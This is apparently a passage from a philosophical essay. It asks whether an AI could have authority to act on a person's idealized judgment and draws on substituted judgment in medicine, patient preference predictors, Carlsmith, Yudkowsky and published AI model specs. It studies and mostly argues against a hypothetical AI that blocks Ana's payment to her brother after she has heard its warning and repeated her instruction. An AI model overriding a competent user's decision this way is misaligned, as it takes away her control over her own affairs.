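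To go further, a follower of Raz has to decide whether the subject must believe that an authority meets the conditions. Kirby raises this question and finds support for both answers in Raz's writings. Raz says that people under authority remain self-reliant because their own judgment leads them to recognize it. He also says that a government acting on true principles can have authority over citizens whose mistaken values will never let them accept it.

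Raz might try to reconcile these by requiring only that people be capable "in principle" of seeing that the government is right. Kirby asks what this capability could be in someone who has inquired sincerely and remains unconvinced. Saying that he would agree if he held different beliefs doesn't help, because even a dog might recognize a government's authority if it had a philosopher's mind.

If authority requires actual belief, Ana keeps her self-reliance, but the AI loses its authority over the payment once she sincerely concludes that it is wrong about her brother. As Kirby notes, its authority would then very nearly depend on her consent. The AI would also have no authority in the one variant where it acts against her stated decision.

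If authority doesn't require Ana's belief, the AI might be able to bind her in variant D, provided it also meets the other conditions. But then it can no longer claim that it only carries out her own authority. Raz imagines a government telling its subjects, "We are better able to decide how you should act." That government openly claims authority over them, and the argument for self-sourced authority was supposed to make such a claim unnecessary. Ana would have to obey because the AI serves her reasons well, whether or not any version of her would agree. And because an authority can make some mistakes and still be binding, she might have a duty to refuse her brother even if the AI had misjudged her and a fully informed Ana would have sent the money.

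Like a duty based on normative consent, this one wouldn't give the AI permission to block the payment. Raz also distinguishes authority from justified force. In his example, someone may be right to knock out people with dangerous diseases and lock them up to protect the public, but he isn't exercising authority over them.

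## How medicine decides for patients as they would have decided

Doctors often have to treat people who cannot say what they want. An adult with capacity, which roughly means the ability to understand and make a medical choice, decides about her own treatment. When she loses capacity, somebody else decides, and in many countries that person must try to choose what she would have chosen. This is called substituted judgment, and it is the closest existing practice to an AI that acts on a person's idealized judgment. Several research groups now want software to help with it, so there is some evidence about how well a machine can predict what a person would choose.

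*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a question and a moral claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity. The moral claim is that the surrogate, who decides for her, ought to make that decision, even if he would prefer another or thinks another would be better for her. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, surrogates traditionally use the best-interest standard, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) describes as aiming to maximize her welfare.

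According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults lack the capacity to make an important decision about their care when it is due. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with one such patient, S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

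### Who decides for S

If S had named a surrogate, the doctors would turn to that person. Otherwise, as the medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck explains, clinicians follow a legal hierarchy and rely on the next of kin. So a surrogate's power comes from the patient's appointment or from the law, not from being good at predicting her. If S's old roommate understood her better than her husband did, the doctors would be wise to listen to the roommate, but that wouldn't make the roommate her surrogate. Estlund's objection therefore applies even here, where everyone agrees that the patient's own values should decide.

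The law can also let a surrogate speak for a patient without giving the surrogate the final decision. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) explains that doctors in Singapore who are deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests, but don't have to follow her care plan or the instructions of a proxy she legally appointed.

S's incapacity matters because it leaves her with no present decision to override. The doctors must either continue the feeding or stop it, and she can't accept or refuse. Her case resembles variant B, in which Ana is on a plane and the AI can't reach her. If S recovered and asked to go on living, her husband could no longer decide for her, however well he knew her values. Substituted judgment therefore doesn't support the AI in variant D, where Ana has heard the warning and still wants to send the money.

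Some patients who lack capacity can still express wishes. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say that doctors should ask about these wishes, both as clues to what the patient used to want and because they may deserve consideration in their own right.

### How well relatives guess

Human surrogates are usually said to predict which treatments patients would want with about 68% accuracy. The figure comes from a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the 16 studies behind it. Researchers gave people hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked which treatments they would want. They separately asked each person's surrogate to predict the answers. The studies covered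 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of people and their surrogates, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment.

A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, so an average of 68% is not impressive. Accuracy also varies widely. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, lists studies with agreement from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one of them, surrogates were right between 17% and 97% of the time, depending on the scenario. In another, surrogates who had already discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate.

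Wendler told Kusterbeck that many surrogates find it distressing to guess what the patient would want. They may feel responsible for the death if they stop treatment, and guilty about the patient's suffering if they continue it.

### Predicting from other people, and from the patient's own words

Wendler and the bioethicist Annette Rid proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to do better. It would use large surveys to learn how treatment preferences vary with facts such as age and sex, and then use those facts about a patient to predict what she would want.

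*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working version based on machine learning. The researchers used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on health and aging. They built three models to predict whether someone would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if her heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used the kind of data that hospital records usually contain, and the third used richer information about each person's preferences. When tested on people whose answers had been held back from training, the models were up to 70.6% accurate. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners.

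In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, which would rely mainly on information about the patient herself. They would further train a large language model on her emails, medical records, blog posts and similar material, or on interviews and questionnaires, until it could answer as she would. They call the result a "digital psychological twin". As of early 2026, they had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype, so nobody knows whether a P4 would predict patients' preferences better than relatives do.

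A general-purpose model can predict a person's treatment choices fairly well from much less information. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng et al. gave GPT-4 a few of a person's answers to questions about treatments and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time in the main experiments. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten and then leveled off.

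Earp and colleagues hope for about 85% accuracy, citing a project at Stanford and Google DeepMind that simulated 1,052 people from long interviews. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. If people repeated, say, 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched about 68% of the answers (0.85 × 0.80) rather than 85%. No predictor can be expected to match a person's answers more reliably than that person repeats them.

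### Fifteen people train a proxy

Sim and colleagues tested something closer to a personal agent. Fifteen people aged 40 and over told a system built on GPT-4o what they valued in daily life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain or expense they would accept to live longer. They then went through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and its reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's instructions for the next round.

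The participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and they changed their minds after reading its reasons. Its recommendations matched their original choices in only 56 cases (74.7%).

Much of that match may come from the scenarios rather than from anything the agent learned about the person. Sim and colleagues list every choice, so we can test a cruder method on the same cases. Predicting "yes" for everybody in the two scenarios with the better prognosis, and "no" for everybody in the other three, would have been right in 53 cases. This rule does almost as well as the agent without using any information about anyone's values, although such a rule is easier to find after seeing the choices.

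The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent may have pointed out something the participants had missed, moving them toward what they would choose if better informed, or it may simply have talked them into a different answer. A count of agreements doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. Likewise, if Ana changed her mind after talking with her AI, the AI could record a success in either case.

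### The complaint about impersonal data

Critics of the population predictor argued that it uses the wrong kind of evidence. Even if most 26-year-old women would refuse feeding in S's condition, deciding for S on that basis seems a poor way of respecting her in particular. The predictor is also likely to be wrong about people who are unusual for their age or background, or whom the survey barely covered.

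A predictor trained on patient records might also mistake a family's distrust of hospitals for a deep wish for CPR. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust of medicine.

Earp and colleagues designed the P4 to answer the complaint by using evidence about the patient herself. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped to build the Swiss model, objected that this isn't enough, because respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding her reasons, which takes a rich personal relationship. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know that Grandpa would refuse treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody understands why. This seems right, and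 it fits Enoch's point that a surgeon who has a patient's signature doesn't usually need to know why she signed. Unlike the signature, though, Grandpa's refusal is a prediction and not something he has done.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 can't do what it was designed to do. If the patient's digital records contain evidence of what she would want, the family should look at that evidence directly. If they don't, the P4's language model will fill the gap with patterns it learned from other people, which the P4 was meant to avoid.

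Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralyzed if she survived. Suppose she wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralyzed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family would learn more from the message, because they could see when she wrote it, to whom, and how seriously. If Alice never wrote anything about this, the P4 will still produce an answer, which may be worded just as confidently.

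In the most realistic version, the evidence conflicts. Alice long belonged to a church that opposed withdrawing life support, and she often repeated its teaching to her family. Recently she told a friend about her doubts but hid them from her family because she feared their judgment. A model trained on all her messages may reflect the view she expressed most often, even though she no longer holds it.

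Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search Alice's records and show her family and doctors what she wrote on each side of the question, with dates and sources. They would decide what the passages meant. But the search could violate privacy by exposing an affair or a friend's secrets along with the evidence.

The dilemma is a strong objection to a system that gives only an answer, but it leaves out evidence that is useful only in combination. S might never have mentioned artificial feeding, but she might have stopped two treatments because they kept her from working, and told her sister that she dreaded being dependent. A retriever could find all of this, but someone would still have to infer whether she would want the feeding tube. Relatives are not especially good at such inferences, and a predictor might be better. Showing the evidence with the prediction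 would meet much of Marchegiani's criticism, and Earp and colleagues suggest that a P4 could cite an old email to support its answer.

### Annoni on what autonomy requires

The bioethicist Marco Annoni argues in *It is not about autonomy* (2024) that even a perfect prediction would not be enough to respect a patient's autonomy, because that depends on whether she took part in the decision as well as whether she got the "right" treatment. He thinks the P4 might still be worth having, because it could honor what was distinctive about the patient and relieve her relatives of part of their burden.

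Earp and colleagues answered that a P4 draws on what the patient said and did, and so keeps a real connection with her values. In Marchegiani's account of the exchange, Annoni objected that the patient must have expressed her preference "through some specific act of self-determination", such as signing an advance directive. Her emails and browsing history may reveal her attitudes, which are not the same as decisions.

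A correct prediction can serve nonalienation, one of Enoch's two kinds of autonomy, because it gives S a treatment that fits her commitments. It can't serve the other kind, sovereignty, because S hasn't decided anything, but neither can a correct guess by her relatives. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, likewise notes that if autonomy means sovereignty, prediction by a surrogate is as futile as prediction by a computer. So Annoni's argument gives no reason to prefer the husband's guess to the P4's.

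This point counts much more strongly against an AI overruling Ana. Ana exercises self-determination when she repeats her instruction, while the people around S have to settle for something less because S can't exercise it now.

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, try to avoid the dispute. They grant, for the sake of argument, an implausibly strong version of the complaint about impersonal data, and suggest using predictors to help with best-interest decisions, which are common in intensive care. A prediction would then be evidence about what would be good for the patient, and nobody would need to present it as her own judgment. This is a sensible concession in a hospital, where somebody must choose. Ana's AI could not make it and still claim to follow her judgment, since a system that blocks her payment in her best interests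 is openly overruling her.

### Whether an accurate predictor would take over

Earp and colleagues defend the P4 mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. Relatives often guess wrong, some patients have no relatives, and few people write advance directives that cover the situation they end up in, so even an imperfect predictor could be an improvement. They want hospitals to use it as one source of evidence, to make it optional unless the patient is known to have wanted it, and to keep human surrogates and doctors responsible for the decision.

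Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues doubt that the P4 would stay in that role. In *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, published in Bioethics Today, they worry that if it worked as well as its designers hope, doctors and families might have a moral or even legal obligation to follow it. If the rule is to do what the patient would have chosen, and the P4 predicts that choice best, a husband who disagrees with the prediction will need a good explanation. An anonymous reviewer quoted by Earp and colleagues also feared that surrogates would feel pressure to use the tool even if nobody required it.

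Earp and colleagues acknowledge the risk and suggest small, controlled trials to measure such pressure. They add that a conflict with the P4 could be useful if it made a relative ask whether he was thinking of the patient or of himself. A husband who has been avoiding a painful decision may need that challenge, but one who remembers a conversation missing from the P4's data may give in too easily.

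### Approving the predictor in advance

Another response to Annoni is to ask patients while they can still answer. In *Beyond presumed autonomy* (2025), Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya, two intensive-care doctors at the Mayo Clinic, propose a P4-assisted living will. A person who still has capacity would consent to the use of a P4 and check that the resulting document fits her values. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya call a complete and unchecked transfer of a patient's autonomy to the software "AI paternalism" and consider it probably inappropriate. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have similarly suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to correct.

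This proposal allows two kinds of approval. If S had read a prediction about artificial feeding and signed it, she would have made an ordinary advance directive with a computer's help. The prediction's accuracy would hardly matter, because she could have crossed it out. If she had instead agreed that doctors should follow whatever the P4 predicted in situations she had never considered, that would have been more like appointing a proxy. The P4's later predictions would still be guesses, but it would have a role in her care because she had agreed to it.

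In either case, the P4 has a claim to a role in the decision because she approved it. An equally accurate P4 that somebody built from her emails without asking her would have no comparable claim. Ana's approval matters in the same way in variant C, where her AI delays the payment under a rule she signed.

### What the accuracy figures measure

All of these accuracy figures compare predictions with what people said they would want. Nobody can directly check a prediction about S, because she can't confirm it now and never will if the doctors stop treatment and she dies. Earp and colleagues point out that even if she recovered, illness might have changed her so much that her answer would no longer show what she would have said before. So researchers put hypothetical questions to people who have capacity and treat their answers as correct.

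Those answers can rest on mistakes. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* that older adults in Switzerland who overestimated how many people survive CPR were more likely to want it. A model that learns to predict such answers will also predict the effects of the mistake, so the better it does on the test, the more faithfully it may reproduce choices that people would change if they knew the facts.

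A perfect model of people's better-informed selves would do worse on the usual test. Suppose one person in five would change her answer about CPR after learning the survival rates. A system that always predicted the better-informed answer would score 80%, and it would be marked wrong only in the cases where idealization changed the answer.

Earp and colleagues, who designed the P4, say that it should predict which treatment fits the patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to choose another. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles would have made him refuse drugs through a drip. But if researchers tested the P4 by asking that man what he would choose, he might say that he would refuse, and they would then count the prediction that fits his deeper values as an error.

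Researchers could test small corrections by telling people the real survival rates and asking again. They can't ask a version of the person with unlimited information or much better reasoning, because no such person exists. The nine reversals in Singapore also show that it can be hard to know whether a second answer is better informed or only the result of persuasion. A designer who says that an AI is 82% accurate about Ana's idealized judgment therefore has no direct way to confirm it.

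### What 82% is worth when Ana disagrees

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to who is right when Ana and the AI disagree. So even if the designer could establish that the AI is more accurate than Ana, that would be a weak reason for it to overrule her.

Take a choice with only two options, and call an answer right if a better-informed Ana would give it. Assume that Ana is right 80% of the time, that the AI is right 82% of the time, and that their errors are independent. These figures are invented for illustration. In a thousand such decisions, we would expect:

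| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana right** | 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.656, or 656 decisions | 0.80 × 0.18 = 0.144, or 144 decisions |
| **Ana wrong** | 0.20 × 0.82 = 0.164, or 164 decisions | 0.20 × 0.18 = 0.036, or 36 decisions |

With two options, Ana and the AI disagree only when exactly one of them is right, which happens in 164 + 144 = 308 decisions. The AI is right in 164 of these, or about 53%. If it overruled her all 308 times, it would correct 164 mistakes and introduce 144 new ones, leaving her with 20 more right answers.

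The errors might not be independent, since an AI that learned about Ana from her own statements could share some of her mistakes. She and the AI would then disagree less often, and the AI would be right in a larger share of the disagreements. If they disagreed in only 100 decisions, the AI would be right in 60 and Ana in 40. The net gain would still be 20 decisions, because it depends only on the two-point difference in accuracy.

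The same calculation applies to the husband and the predictor. If a surrogate is right 68% of the time and a predictor 70.6%, and their errors are independent, the predictor is again right in about 53% of their disagreements. This small advantage is a reason to look at the evidence again, but it only weakly supports letting the predictor decide.

An AI can be more confident in one case than its average suggests. Ana's AI was 85% sure that a better-informed Ana would refuse to invest in the restaurant. In variant D, it has since learned that she heard the warning and still wants to invest, which is evidence about what she would choose with full information. If we still assume that Ana's decisions are right 80% of the time and independent of the AI's errors, the chance that the AI is right and she is wrong is 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17, and the chance of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The AI's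 confidence should therefore fall from 85% to 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.12), or about 59%.

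## Who defines and interprets the idealized self

The AI's confidence that a better-informed Ana would refuse, whether 85% or 59%, is meaningful only if there is a definite way of informing her. As Velleman's objection suggested, somebody has to decide what she learns, in what order and for how long. Ana hasn't done this, so the AI's designers must have, perhaps without realizing that they were making a decision about Ana or her brother.

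If the designers' choices can change the verdict, appealing to Ana's own judgment may only shift Estlund's objection from the AI to its designers. When she asks what makes the AI boss, they point to her informed self, and she can then ask what entitles them to define that self.

### Two honest ways to inform Ana

Suppose the designers inform a simulated Ana by giving her the financial facts. She learns that the lease runs out in eight months, the restaurant barely covers its wages, and several similar restaurants nearby have closed. This Ana refuses to invest.

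Now suppose they instead give her a vivid experience of her brother's situation. She spends a simulated week in his kitchen. She sees that, after ten years of drifting between jobs, he now gets up at five to buy fish, and she hears what he thinks will happen to him if the place closes. This version of Ana decides to invest. Both versions have learned only true things, and both know more than the Ana who gave the instruction.

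The designers might hope to avoid choosing by supplying all of it. But then they have to put it in some order, and the order may matter:

| What the simulated Ana learns | What she decides |
|---|---|
| Financial facts only | Refuse |
| Her brother's situation only | Invest |
| Financial facts, then her brother's situation | Invest, accepting that she may lose the money |
| Her brother's situation, then financial facts | Offer 20,000 euros once he has a new lease |

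These results are invented, but the effect will be familiar to anyone who has fallen in love with a house before reading the surveyor's report. An AI could describe all four Anas with perfect accuracy and still be unable to determine which one to follow.

The 85% figure doesn't show which method produced it. Suppose it came from the first method, and that under the second the AI would give only a 30% chance that Ana refuses. The designers might try to be fair by weighting the methods equally, which yields 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.575. Splitting the weight makes sense when one of two answers is right and nobody knows which, as with Fred's boxes, but in Ana's case there may be no right answer.

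### Choices that come before the verdict

The designers also need a description of Ana as she is now. She says that family comes first, but her bank records show nine years of careful saving. The designers must also decide which of her feelings are distortions. Suppose she feels guilty because her parents paid for her degree but not for her brother's training. The idealized Ana may keep the money if the designers remove the guilt as a distortion, but she may send it to him if they treat the guilt as a fair sense of what she owes him.

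Yudkowsky's example of Fred, who has decided to murder a man called Steve, raises a similar problem. Fred says that Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This method sides with what Fred believes about himself over what he feels. Few people would object to that in a case of murder, but it is much less obvious that Ana's guilt should be treated the same way.

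Designers must then decide what counts as information. Believers and atheists disagree about whether scripture does, but the problem arises even when Ana's brother describes his own prospects. Designers must decide whether his confidence is evidence about the restaurant or pressure that a well-informed Ana would learn to ignore.

The designers must also say which kinds of reasoning the simulated Ana may use. Yudkowsky's formula includes what people would want if they "thought faster", which he says he arbitrarily takes to cover thinking smarter. A smarter Ana might insist on consistency, notice that 60,000 euros would do far more good for strangers than for her brother, and conclude that she should neither give it to the restaurant nor keep it. Whether that is Ana reasoning well or turning into somebody else depends on how much consistency the designers demand.

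The process also has to stop somewhere. Ana might refuse after a day with the file, relent after a month, and find the question trivial after twenty simulated years. Yudkowsky suggests that, for humanity as a whole, distant versions of ourselves should find it easier to stop something than to start it, though he is unsure whether this rule should be in the system from the beginning. Applied to Ana, the rule would let a distant, barely recognizable version of her block the payment more easily than make it, and a blocked payment is not a neutral outcome for her brother.

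People's extrapolated wishes may be too unpredictable or contradictory to act on. In that case, Yudkowsky would have an early version of his system leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. This is sensible engineering, but if the system calls anyone, it calls a programmer rather than the person whose wishes it is extrapolating.

### Whether one procedure is the right one

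None of this would matter much if there were one correct way to idealize a person. Designers would still have to choose how to work out the person's idealized judgment, but they wouldn't decide what that judgment is.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of that person would value. He had been inclined to accept this view, but he doubts that there is a correct procedure for idealizing a person, and three problems trouble him. The first is circularity, since we may need to know what good judgment is before we can say which changes improve a person's judgment. The second is indeterminacy, because different procedures may produce selves who disagree, with nothing further to settle which of them counts. The third, which he calls passivity, is that someone who holds the view may keep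 trying to find out what she would value, when at some point she may have to decide.

Carlsmith concludes that idealization can't provide a privileged standard of value unless the procedures happen to converge. He still accepts that someone who already values a thing can be wrong about how to get it, as Fred is when he asks for box A. He also accepts that a person can choose how much authority to give to what a hypothetical self would say. On this view, the informed Ana has authority only if the actual Ana gives it to her.

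A defender of the AI can reasonably reply that for many decisions, all sensible procedures converge on the same answer. Ana wouldn't want to send the money to the wrong account number, however long she spent in her brother's kitchen. Designers could have the AI run dozens of procedures and treat a verdict as hers only if nearly all of them produce it. The designers would still have to choose the procedures, but adding or dropping one would rarely change the result.

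This would considerably reduce the designers' influence, but the AI would also give no answer on many of the decisions where someone might want an idealized self's guidance. Ana's four simulations disagree because she cares about both her brother and her security and has never had to rank them.

### Which self an adviser should follow

People also change while an AI is advising them. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang (2025) considers AI advisers that try to help each user live better by the user's own standards. He prefers them to advisers built around utilitarianism or Calvinism, because a user has little reason to choose one of those unless she already half believes its doctrine. A personalized adviser would keep one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to become, and would advise her on closing the gap.

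Lang's Anchoring Problem arises when the user rejects the second model. For example, a lapsed vegetarian's host offers her meat. Her adviser reminds her of the person she hoped to be, and she replies that she has no such hope. The adviser can hold her to the values she started with, and risk missing a real change of mind, or accept whatever she says now, and risk helping her make excuses.

Lang lists three possible explanations for the person's reply: the model was wrong about her from the start, she has changed, or she still holds the old value and is denying it out of weakness or poor self-knowledge. It may be impossible to tell which is true from her words alone. Suppose Ana told her AI in January that she wanted to stop rescuing her brother, but orders the payment in March. She may have relapsed, or she may have decided that her January resolution was unkind.

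His remedy is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other. The adviser might ask Ana whether she meant what she said in January, what she felt when it reminded her, and what seems different now. She can also ask it to explain its doubts. She has to show that her values have changed, but she doesn't have to defend the new ones. A sudden, important and poorly explained change needs more evidence than a small one. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are.

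Lang sides by default with the values a person has endorsed after reflection, but he allows exceptions. He mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that helping him is wrong. An adviser that strictly followed Huck's considered opinions would have told him to turn Jim in.

Co-reasoning gives Ana a part in interpreting herself, which is more than most proposals offer. But the designers still have to supply a theory of weakness of will and of how values change, and Lang says an adviser must take a position on these topics. Lang also says that the adviser holds the user accountable by refusing to revise its models without good reason, not by vetoing or coercing her. This is true if the system only gives advice. But if it also runs Ana's bank account and releases money only when a payment fits its model of her, it can block her spending by refusing to revise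 that model.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz objects that a personalized language model tries to predict what the person has to decide. Lang replies that this objection applies only to systems that dictate to their users, because co-reasoning leaves the decision with the person. But he sees a related danger, that a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false description and then grow into it. If an AI persuades Ana that she is cautious, she may become cautious, which would make its model of her accurate.

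### Reading one's own values into someone else

People tend to read their own moral values into another person's true self, which should worry anyone who wants to speak for it. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), the psychologists George Newman and Paul Bloom and the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people whether various kinds of behavior reflected what someone was really like deep down. Participants more often saw the true self in behavior that they considered morally good.

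A second study showed that this depended on the participants' own moral values. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about which behavior expressed a person's true self, and each group tended to choose the behavior it approved of. In a third study, the researchers varied whether the behavior came from the person's beliefs or feelings. The pattern remained, so participants were not simply assuming that the true self consists of feelings, or of considered beliefs.

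The experiments tested ordinary observers who had only a few lines of information. A sister or a close friend would have more evidence and might do better. Still, the experiments make it hard to trust the feeling that one knows what someone really wants despite how she behaves. A frugal designer, for example, may sincerely conclude that Ana really wants to be frugal, even though she acts generously.

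A language model could acquire the same habit from its training. Choi, Hong and Kim found in *People will agree what I think* (2024) that language models showed a false consensus effect, which in people is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's opinions. That bias is about people in general, and an AI with years of Ana's messages could correct for much of it. It seems most likely to persist on questions her messages don't cover, which always include what her idealized self would think.

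Designers could test for the bias by giving the same file on Ana to several models trained toward different values. If the cautious model predicts that an informed Ana would be cautious, and the generous model predicts that she would be generous, at least one prediction reflects the model's own training rather than Ana. The usual accuracy tests might miss this because nobody has the informed Ana's answers to check against.

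### What two companies tell their models

AI companies already have to decide how far their systems should look past what a person asks for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its model Claude. Joe Carlsmith, one of its lead authors, also doubted that any way of idealizing a person is privileged.

Anthropic's guidelines for Claude appeal to an idealized self when they discuss reliance. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it when this is against their interests, but may let them rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. Lang's problem then arises on a small scale, because in January she wanted to learn programming and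 tonight she wants working code by nine o'clock. The phrase "on reflection" doesn't settle which wish should take priority, so Claude has to interpret what she wants, using habits that Anthropic trained into it.

Elsewhere Askell and colleagues limit how far Claude may take such interpretation. Claude should not assume too much about what users "really" want, and should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It should also respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it that way. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about people's long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and they admit that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult.

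OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its other system rules, then the instructions of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. At the bottom are guidelines that context alone can override. OpenAI says it puts as many of its instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid being paternalistic. In one example, a user asks whether to leave her boyfriend, and the approved answer begins by telling her that only she can decide.

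OpenAI's rules for AI agents apply more directly to Ana's case. They require an agent and its user to agree on what the agent may do. The agent must stay within those limits even if going further "seems to be in the user's best interest". It may push back politely when a request is against the user's interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. If Ana's agreement with her AI covers making payments and doesn't mention blocking them, then under these rules the AI should warn her and then pay, as in variant A.

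But OpenAI also supplies some of the user's values. It tells its models to assume, when instructions are ambiguous, that users have goals like those of an average, reasonable person. Without evidence to the contrary, the models should also assume a weak preference for self-actualization, kindness, the pursuit of truth and general flourishing. OpenAI is asking its models to presume the goodness that Newman, Bloom and Knobe's participants found deep inside other people. This assumption is kind and probably does little harm, especially since a user can override it by saying what she wants, but it is still OpenAI's description of her.

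OpenAI makes at least one exception that the user can't override. In one example, a user who hasn't slept for two nights and feels close to universal truths asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply suggests rest and a conversation with a professional or someone she trusts, and OpenAI treats just listing flights as a violation. Most people would want a friend to respond similarly. But the example shows that OpenAI decides when a person's request is a poor guide to what would help her, and the model has to recognize such cases from a few sentences. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17.

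OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against training models to choose which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It adds that greater intelligence can't settle how to trade one value against another, so people need written rules that they can debate. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the Model Spec, the company takes public criticism into account, and staff from several departments approve the final text.

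Both companies describe how they want their models to behave and acknowledge that the models sometimes fall short. Neither asks its model to overrule a competent adult because her better-informed self would have chosen differently. Guesses about what people would want serve mostly to interpret requests and to limit what the model does. Even so, each company decided for itself which guesses its model should start from.

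### Keeping the programmers' values out

Yudkowsky worried about this power from the start. He expected programmers to be tempted to write their own few great moral principles into a machine, and he wanted to prevent it because even well-meaning programmers could be badly wrong. He asked what advice he would give to terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would want them to rely on what they would think if they knew more, not on their present beliefs, and to include the rest of humanity. They would want the same of him, so he concluded that he should follow that advice himself.

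He adds that once the system is running, the programmers must not steer it toward results they like, although they may switch it off before the point of no return. If their first definition of volition gives terrible results, they may try others, up to perhaps three definitions in all. He calls this 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since picking one of three options takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information.

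Designers who can try three ways of informing Ana and keep the one they find most sensible have up to about 1.6 bits of influence over the result. That is tiny compared with what it would take to specify the future of humanity, but Ana's question is whether to send the money, and a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit. The designers may therefore have enough influence to decide it.

A defender could reply that someone can have discretion without being in charge. A translator who turns an English novel into French must decide in every conversation whether "you" is *tu* or *vous*, but this gives her no authority over the author. A trustee may have wide discretion over how to invest a family's money, but he can't use it as he likes. Designers who try honestly to serve Ana's values may seem to be in the same position.

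This reply is right that discretion alone doesn't make anyone a boss. The designers would be much worse if they secretly took a commission from rival restaurants. But other people can read the text the translator works from and tell her that she has made two old friends sound like strangers. The trustee works under a deed, and the family can take him to court if he ignores it. Ana's designers have no text by the informed Ana and no deed she signed, so they are more like a trustee who wrote the deed himself after working out what the family would have put in it.

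A designer who has no opinion on whether Ana should invest in the restaurant must still choose between the financial file and the kitchen. Yudkowsky concedes the general point, writing that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He adds that he would have no obligation to change his mind if he disagreed with humanity's extrapolated volition.

### Letting the idealized self choose the procedure

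Perhaps the designers could let the idealized self make this choice too. Yudkowsky wants each person's volition extrapolated "as we wish that extrapolated", so Ana's better-informed self could say how the AI should inform her.

Some procedure has to produce the Ana who makes this choice. If the designers pick that procedure, they have chosen which version of Ana decides. If a still better-informed Ana picks it, another procedure must produce her, and the same problem repeats without end.

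Yudkowsky tries to stop the regress. We can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, because we would need to know what wisdom is before we could apply the definition. But we can start with plainer improvements, such as knowing more and thinking faster, and ask the resulting person what wisdom is. We can then use her answer to produce another person and ask again. If the answers eventually stop changing, the final self approves of the procedure that made her.

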